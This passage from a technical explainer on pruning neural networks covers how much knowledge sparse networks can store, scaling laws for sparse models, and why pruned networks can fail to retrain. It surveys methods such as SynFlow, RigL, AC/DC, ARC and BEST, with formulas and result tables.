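A quantization experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that a compressed network can lose knowledge even when it has enough total room to store it. Their models stored about 2 bits of facts per weight. Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored facts to 0.7 bits per weight, even though 4 bits should have been twice the room the facts needed.

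Irrelevant training text also takes up a model's capacity. In another of their experiments, useful biographies made up an eighth of the training text and the rest was junk. With 100 appearances per useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks an article's source, reduced this 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Without the token, even models that saw each useful fact 1,000 times stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk on only 100 appearances. A small pruned model retrained on general web text may therefore use much of its capacity on things nobody tests.

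The weights that a mixture-of-experts model leaves unused on a given token still store facts, so removing experts reduces the room for facts even if the router seldom selects those experts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their weights for each token, yet they stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models with the same total number of weights. Li likewise found that a model's total weight count predicts its factual recall better than the number it uses per token.

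Finally, the inequality assumes that each weight in a pruned network stores as much as a weight in a dense one (a network without zeros). It might store more when pruning is unstructured, because the positions of the remaining weights also carry information. By the earlier calculation for masks, these positions could carry up to 3.7 bits per surviving weight at 81.25% sparsity.

### What one surviving weight is worth

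In *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) compared sparse and dense networks by loss instead of stored facts. They trained image transformers and T5, an older kind of language model, at sparsities of 0%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%. They pruned by magnitude from one quarter to three quarters of the way through training. The final networks had between 0.7 million and 85 million remaining weights.

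The losses fitted this formula, where $n$ is the number of surviving weights, $D$ is the amount of training data and the other letters are fitted constants:

$$L = \bigl(a(1-s)^{b} + g\bigr)\,\frac{1}{n^{\beta}} + \left(\frac{A}{D}\right)^{\gamma} + L_{\min}$$

The first term is the loss due to having few weights, the second is the loss due to having little data, and $L_{\min}$ is the loss that no model can eliminate. Sparsity affects only the first term. For a fixed number of surviving weights, higher sparsity gives a lower loss because those weights were selected during training from a larger starting network.

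To find a dense network's equivalent size, one asks how many dense weights $m$ would make the first term equally small. The answer is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \left(\frac{a + g}{a(1-s)^{b} + g}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For T5, the constants are $a = 16.8$, $b = 0.722$, $g = 45.0$ and $\beta = 0.245$. At 75% sparsity, $0.25^{0.722}$ is 0.368, so the fraction is $61.8/51.2 = 1.21$. Raising it to the power $1/0.245$ gives 2.16. A T5 model with 75% of its weights removed therefore does as well as a dense model with 2.16 times as many weights as the pruned model has left, if both train on the same amount of data.

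| Sparsity | Dense weights per surviving weight | Equivalent dense network, as a share of the parent's size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 80% |
| 75% | 2.16 | 54% |
| 81.25% | 2.37 | 44% |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 33% |

The results for image transformers were almost identical at the three sparsities that Frantar and colleagues tested. (The 81.25% row comes from putting that sparsity into the formula.)

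Each surviving weight contributes more as sparsity rises, but not enough to make up for the missing ones. The last column is always below 100%, so a sparse network trained on the same data as its full-size parent should always have a higher loss. The P2 law for retraining also predicts a permanent gap after depth pruning, though its fits gave conflicting results for width pruning.

More training data can make up for some of the difference. Frantar and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.54 for a dense T5 model with 1 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, and 1.48 for an 80% sparse one with 200 million weights left, trained on 100 billion tokens. So a pruned network can reach a lower loss than a parent that stopped training early, even though it could never match the same parent trained for as long.

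The advantage depends on being free to choose which weights survive. With 2:4 sparsity, which keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, the factor was 1.56, about the same as for unstructured pruning at 50%. Keeping only one in four gave 1.62, well below the 2.16 for unstructured pruning at the same sparsity. Frantar and colleagues suspect this pattern is too restrictive to add much capacity. Structured pruning leaves no scattered weights whose positions could carry extra information.

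For the 8-billion-weight parent, unstructured pruning to 1.5 billion weights would give the equivalent of a dense network with about 3.6 billion. If facts followed the same rule as loss, that network could hold about 7.1 billion bits, which is 44% of what a full parent knew or 89% of what a half-full one knew. This estimate is much higher than the one from the simple inequality, but still too low for either parent. It is also a large extrapolation. Frantar and colleagues checked the formula on one larger model, with 2.3 billion weights before pruning, and the prediction was close. But they measured loss, and a sparse network might reduce its loss by predicting common words better without holding more facts.

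They also compared pruning image transformers that had already finished training with pruning new ones during training. At 50% and 75% sparsity, the new networks needed 4.0 to 4.9 times as much data to reach the same loss, not counting the data used to train the parent. At 87.5%, they needed only 2.5 to 2.7 times as much. Starting from a trained parent therefore saved less training when the remaining network was smaller, much as Xu and colleagues found when they removed layers from a language model.

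### Weights that help before they go

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found a simpler rule for networks pruned during training. They took a standard formula for the loss of dense language models and replaced the number of weights with $\bar N$, the average number over the whole of training:

$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $D$ is again the amount of training text, and the other letters are newly fitted constants. Suppose a network starts with 1 billion weights and ends with 200 million, which is 80% sparsity. With the schedule Jin and colleagues recommend, it has about 400 million weights on average, so it should match a dense network with 400 million. Each remaining weight is then equivalent to two weights in a dense network. Frantar and colleagues' formula gives 2.3 at the same sparsity, so the two laws roughly agree.

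Jin and colleagues fitted their formula to 30 training runs, with starting sizes of 58 to 468 million weights and sparsities up to 80%. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average. They also trained a larger pair of models. One started with 1.14 billion weights and was pruned to half that number, and the other was a dense model with 1.34 times as many weights as the first had left. They finished with nearly equal values of 2.44 and 2.46, which the paper calls perplexities but which look like losses. Average accuracy was also nearly equal, at 42.42% and 42.45%.

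The rule can't hold for every schedule. Deleting 99% of a network's weights at the very end of training would hardly change the average, but it would ruin the network. Jin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their best models used a quarter of the computation at full size, and models that used half did worse, particularly at high sparsity. Pruning a finished language model and retraining it briefly is close to the extreme case, because nearly all the training happens before pruning. The rule would predict almost full recovery, which most experiments on language models contradict.

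### A limit from the shape of the loss

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, calculate a limit on how few weights a particular trained network can keep if its loss may rise by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. They base the limit on how the network's loss changes as its weights change.

Their answer uses the same geometry as Paul and colleagues' limit on how much one round of pruning can remove. Again, $r_i$ is how far the region of acceptable loss extends in direction $i$, and $R$, the combined size of the deleted weights, is how far pruning moves the network. If the network has $N$ weights, the share it keeps must be at least

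$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

If the region extends the same distance $r$ in every direction, this simplifies to $R^2/(R^2 + r^2)$. The network must keep half of its weights when $R = r$, but only about 1% when the deleted weights are so small that $R$ is a tenth of $r$. A network can therefore lose more weights if those weights are small and if its loss rises slowly around the trained solution.

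Paul and colleagues' condition predicts when pruning should fail. Zhang and colleagues add a formula for when it should succeed, and in their tests the two predictions differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. They also pruned eight image networks by magnitude and compared the smallest share of weights that worked with the share they predicted. FC5 and FC12 are plain networks with 5 and 12 layers, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

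| Network | Data | Predicted minimum kept | Measured minimum kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC5 | CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| FC12 | CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The predictions are all within about half a percentage point, which is impressive for a formula that doesn't use the results of pruning. The relative errors are larger because the percentages are so small, and ResNet-18 needed a third more weights on CIFAR-100 than predicted. Three networks also worked with slightly fewer weights than the predicted minimum, so the limit is approximate.

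The close match also depends on how Zhang and colleagues trained the networks. They penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushed most weights almost to zero before pruning. Without that penalty, the deleted weights may be larger, and the two formulas can give different answers. The derivation also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained weights and that the directions in which the mask lets the weights move are effectively random. The tests didn't include large language models, many of which fail at much lower sparsities unless engineers repair them.

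The calculation also assumes that the weights left after pruning keep their trained values, so it only limits how much a network can be pruned without retraining. A network pruned beyond this limit may still have enough weights for the task, and retraining may reach a good solution far from the parent's.

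## Why can a network that is large enough still fail to relearn?

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it, but it can learn the function only if training finds such a setting. Counting bits helps us judge only whether such a setting exists, not whether training will find it.

### A student that could copy its teacher

To separate a failure of training from a lack of size, we need a task that the small network can certainly represent. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, made such tasks by using the outputs of one small network, the teacher, as the correct answers for another, the student. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. A student with as many neurons as its teacher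 would make no errors if it had the teacher's weights.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of sizes. The table gives the share of runs that got stuck at a solution clearly worse than a perfect copy.

| Neurons in the teacher | Student with the same number | Student with one more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
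| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

In students of up to 20 neurons, no run got stuck when the student had two or more extra neurons. But one extra neuron helped less and less as the networks grew, so two may not be enough for larger ones.

The stuck students had reached local minima. In one example with six neurons, five of the student's neurons nearly matched five of the teacher's. The sixth pointed away from the teacher's remaining neuron, and the other five had each shifted towards that neuron to compensate. Turning the sixth neuron around would eventually have improved the output, but the first small step made it worse.

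Pruning removes the spare units that make this kind of trap rare, so a pruned network could have enough units to represent a good solution but too few for training to find it easily. A pruned network does have one advantage over these students, because fine-tuning starts from trained values that may already be close to a good solution.

### When one layer is empty

Pruning can also make learning impossible by deleting every weight in a single layer. Take a network with three layers and, for simplicity, one weight in each: $a$, $b$ and $c$. For an input $x$, the output is $y = c\,b\,a\,x$, and its slopes with respect to the three weights are

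$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = c\,b\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial b} = c\,a\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial c} = b\,a\,x$$

If pruning deletes $b$, the output is zero for every input. The slopes for $a$ and $c$ both have $b$ as a factor, so they are zero and gradient descent doesn't change those weights. Only $b$ has a useful slope, but the mask holds it at zero. The same happens in a wide network that has lost its whole middle layer, even if millions of weights survive in the other two layers.

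Pruning can remove every weight in a layer, which Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) call layer collapse in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. Language models are less exposed to it, because the signal can also pass around a layer. Tanaka and colleagues measure pruning by the compression ratio, the original number of weights divided by the number left. A network with $N$ weights in $L$ layers can reach a ratio of $N/L$, with one weight left in each layer, before collapse is unavoidable. A pruning method's critical compression is the highest ratio it reaches without emptying a layer.

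Many methods fall far short of $N/L$ because of how they score weights. A common score multiplies each weight by its slope. In the three-weight network, all three scores equal $c\,b\,a\,x$. Tanaka and colleagues proved more generally that, in simple networks without added constants, the scores in every layer add up to the same total. A larger layer divides that total among more weights, so its average score is lower.

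Suppose three layers have 1,000, 10,000 and 100 weights, and the scores in each layer add up to 1. If the weights within a layer share that total equally, each weight scores 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.01, depending on its layer. Keeping the 1,100 highest-scoring weights in one step then deletes the entire middle layer at a compression ratio of about 10, although a ratio of 3,700 is possible with one weight left in each layer. Scores in a real layer vary, which delays this, but in an image network the gradient-based methods still emptied the largest layers first.

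The remedy is to prune a little at a time and recompute the scores after each round. Once half of the middle layer's weights are gone, the remaining 5,000 share the same total score, so their average score doubles. SynFlow, a method by Tanaka and colleagues, does this in 100 rounds. It replaces all weights with their absolute values, feeds in an input of ones, and scores each weight by how much of the output flows through it, so it needs no training data. To keep one weight in 1,000 overall, it keeps about 93% of the remaining weights in each round. Tanaka and colleagues proved that a method of this type reaches the limit of $N/L$, as long as the total score removed in each round is less than the total score of a single layer.

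In tests on 12 combinations of image network and dataset, SynFlow was the most accurate of five pruning methods at compression ratios above about 32, or 97% sparsity. Some of the others could beat it at lower ratios. The SynFlow paper also suggests why the train-prune-reset loop for lottery tickets avoids collapse. Training tends to balance the squared weights between layers, and repeated rounds let that balance adjust as layers shrink.

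### Choosing connections before training

SynFlow prunes a network before it has been trained, which would save a lot of computation if it worked as well as pruning after training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested SynFlow, two other methods, and SNIP, which multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss. The table shows the highest sparsity at which each approach still matched the full network's accuracy.

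| Network | Magnitude, after training | SNIP, before training | SynFlow, before training | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 59% | 59% | 20% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 96.5% | 89.3% | 79% | 20% |

In ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, methods that prune before training matched full accuracy only at sparsities where random pruning did too. In VGG-16, 7% of the weights are enough for full accuracy if they are chosen after training, but not if they are chosen before it.

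Frankle and colleagues then shuffled the masks, so that each layer kept the same number of weights but in random positions. For the masks made before training, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and new random starting values did no harm either. Both changes reduce accuracy when a network is pruned after training. Evidently, the masks made before training were useful only for how many weights they kept in each layer, not for which ones.

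Shuffling helped SynFlow at extreme sparsities in two of the networks. SynFlow tends to cut off whole neurons. In VGG-16 at 93.1% sparsity, it cut off 52% of them, compared with 11% for SNIP. Keeping a path open through every layer therefore doesn't make the rest of the network easy to train.

When Frankle and colleagues applied the methods later in training, the results improved slowly, and the methods' choice of individual weights began to matter. In VGG-16, magnitude pruning needed 26,000 training steps to choose a subnetwork as good as one that combined weights from step 2,000 with a mask from the end of training. So a good subnetwork exists early in training, but the methods can't yet identify it from the weights.

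### Stuck behind a fixed mask

A good mask doesn't guarantee that a network will relearn. Gale and colleagues had found that ResNet-50, given a mask from pruning and new random values, never matched the pruned network. *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* examined the loss between three versions of this network, all with the same mask: the random start, the poor solution that training reached, and the good solution found by pruning.

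The loss falls all the way along a straight line from the random start to the good solution, at every sparsity the researchers tested from 80% to 98%. Gradient descent instead follows the steepest slope at each point, which led it to the poor solution. The straight line between the poor solution and the good one crosses a barrier as high as the loss of an untrained network. The researchers also looked for curved paths between the two. Every path they found that kept the deleted weights at zero still had a barrier, though a much lower one. When those weights could take other values along the way, the loss fell almost steadily from the poor solution to the good one.

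The deleted weights may therefore help training reach a solution that doesn't contain them. The evidence is incomplete, since a path may exist even if the search for a simple curve failed, but it suggests allowing deleted connections to return.

Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, do this with a method named RigL. It starts from a random mask, and every 100 steps it removes the smallest surviving weights in each layer and adds the same number of missing ones. It adds those with the largest gradients, because changing them should reduce the loss fastest, and starts them at zero. The share that it swaps at step $t$ is

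$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{t\pi}{T_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 0.3 and $T_{\text{end}}$ is about three-quarters of the way through training. A layer with 1,000 active weights swaps 300 at first, 150 halfway to $T_{\text{end}}$, and none at the end. The number of active weights never changes. This approach is called dynamic sparse training, and training with a fixed mask is static.

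The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50, which reaches 76.8% without pruning. The figures for gradual pruning come from Gale and colleagues.

| Training | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Smaller network without zeros, similar number of weights | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Moving mask, random additions | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
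| Gradual pruning of a full network | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% |

At 90% sparsity, moving the connections with RigL gained 6.2 points over a fixed random mask, and longer training gained another 3.7. Evci and colleagues also continued training a network that had got stuck with a fixed mask. It stayed stuck under the same mask, but switching to RigL lowered the loss.

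Sundar and Dwaraknath (2021) reproduced RigL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to within 0.1% and found that, with longer training, RigL could match or beat iterative pruning. But Evci and colleagues found that it couldn't match gradual pruning at 75% sparsity when predicting text one character at a time. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't tried the approach much on large language models.

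### Letting all the weights back in for a while

RigL brings back a few connections at a time, while *AC/DC* (Peste, Iofinova and colleagues, 2021) brings them all back at once. It alternates between dense phases, in which every weight trains, and sparse phases, in which only the weights that were largest at the start of the phase remain and train. Each phase typically lasts 5 to 10 epochs, and the last one is sparse. Training usually takes 45–65% of the computation of ordinary training, if the hardware can skip the zeros. At high sparsity, *AC/DC* produced more accurate networks than leading methods that prune a network after training it.

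One experiment, in which a few training images had the wrong labels, suggests that capacity still matters. During dense phases the network easily memorized these labels, but during sparse phases it often assigned the images to their true classes. A sparse network may thus be less able to memorize unusual examples, however well it trains.

Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) studied what the dense phases contribute in *AC/DC on a Budget*. When deleted weights return, they are mostly close to zero but receive large gradients, so some grow enough to enter the next mask. The dense phases also help weights change sign, which was difficult under a fixed mask in earlier lottery-ticket experiments. Most weights in the final network had their final sign by the end of an initial dense warm-up, and most of those that changed sign later did so in dense phases.

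Since only some returning weights matter, Nittala and colleagues replaced the dense phases after the warm-up with phases that take less compute. In these phases, their method, ARC, trains the surviving weights and a limited number of pruned weights, chosen because they have the largest gradients. The table compares AC/DC and RigL with versions of ARC that start the returning weights at zero. In the first row, ARC brings back 10% of the network's weights in each phase that replaces a dense one.

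| Network and data | Sparsity | Measure | RigL | AC/DC | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 95% | Accuracy | 71.6% | 73.8% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 95% | Accuracy | 69.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-2, web text | 80% | Perplexity | 23.07 | 23.03 | 21.25 |

On ImageNet, ARC needed 24% of the computation of dense training, compared with 53% for AC/DC. So a network doesn't need all its missing weights back to escape a poor solution, at least after a dense start. The GPT-2 result is less certain because it comes from one run of a model with only 124 million weights.

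RigL scored low on ImageNet partly because its training used 13% of the compute of dense training. Evci and colleagues had already reached 74.5% at the same sparsity by training with RigL for five times as many steps. A twentieth of ResNet-50's weights is therefore enough to exceed the 73.1% that AC/DC and ARC reached.

### Too small, or badly trained?

When a pruned network misses its target, an engineer can look for the cause by changing the training while keeping the final number of weights the same. The engineer can try training for longer, letting the mask change during training, or, if the network started from random values, starting from the values the surviving weights had in the parent network. If the network reaches the target after any of these changes, it wasn't too small.

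With a fixed mask, training can change only the values of the remaining weights. A moving mask also lets training choose their positions, which allows many more networks of the same size. If training succeeds only when the mask can move, the network had enough weights, but the original mask may have been unable to represent a good solution.

To check whether a particular mask is at fault, one can take a mask that has already held a good solution and train it again from the beginning. Evci and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 mask found by RigL:

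| Starting values | Mask during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New random | Moving | 74.6% |
| Original random | Fixed at the mask RigL had found | 70.8% |
| Original random | Moving, starting from that mask | 73.9% |
| New random | Moving, twice as many steps | 76.1% |

The second network could represent a solution with an accuracy of about 74.6%, because RigL had just found one with the same mask. It reached only 70.8%, hardly better than a network with a fixed random mask, so the shortfall of nearly four points must come from training. The same reasoning applies to the pruned ResNet-50 networks in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, whose masks had also allowed good solutions.

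There is similar evidence for language models. Xu and colleagues retrained narrowed models on 50 billion tokens, starting from either the parent's weights or random ones. The models that started from the parent's weights scored about six points higher, so the ones that started from random weights hadn't reached the best performance possible for a network of that shape.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the apparent limit at high sparsity can shift when training improves. Its method, BEST, removes weights gradually during retraining. It scores weight $i$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat v_i w_i^2$, which is Optimal Brain Damage's saliency with the curvature replaced by $\hat v_i$, a running average of squared gradients that the training software already stores. It ranks weights across the whole model, so some layers can lose more than others. For comparison, Jang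 and colleagues pruned the same model in one step with SparseGPT and retrained it under a fixed mask with the same budget. The table gives perplexity for pruned versions of LLaMA-2-7B; the unpruned model scores 5.47.

| Sparsity | One step, then a fixed mask | BEST |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 35.53 | 19.67 |

The two methods differ in pace, scoring, and how they divide the weights between layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed mask. It does show that models with as few weights as the fixed-mask models can reach a better solution, though perhaps not with the same mask. With 99% of its weights removed, the BEST model had a lower perplexity than the same model had after Lee and colleagues removed 90% with ELSA, although a difference in the amount of training may explain part of the gap.

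BEST's perplexity at 90% sparsity is still about twice the parent's. The cause of the remaining gap is undecided, because another training method might narrow it further. Proving that a network is too small requires an argument about what it can represent, such as the bit count for stored facts, because no number of failed attempts can prove it.
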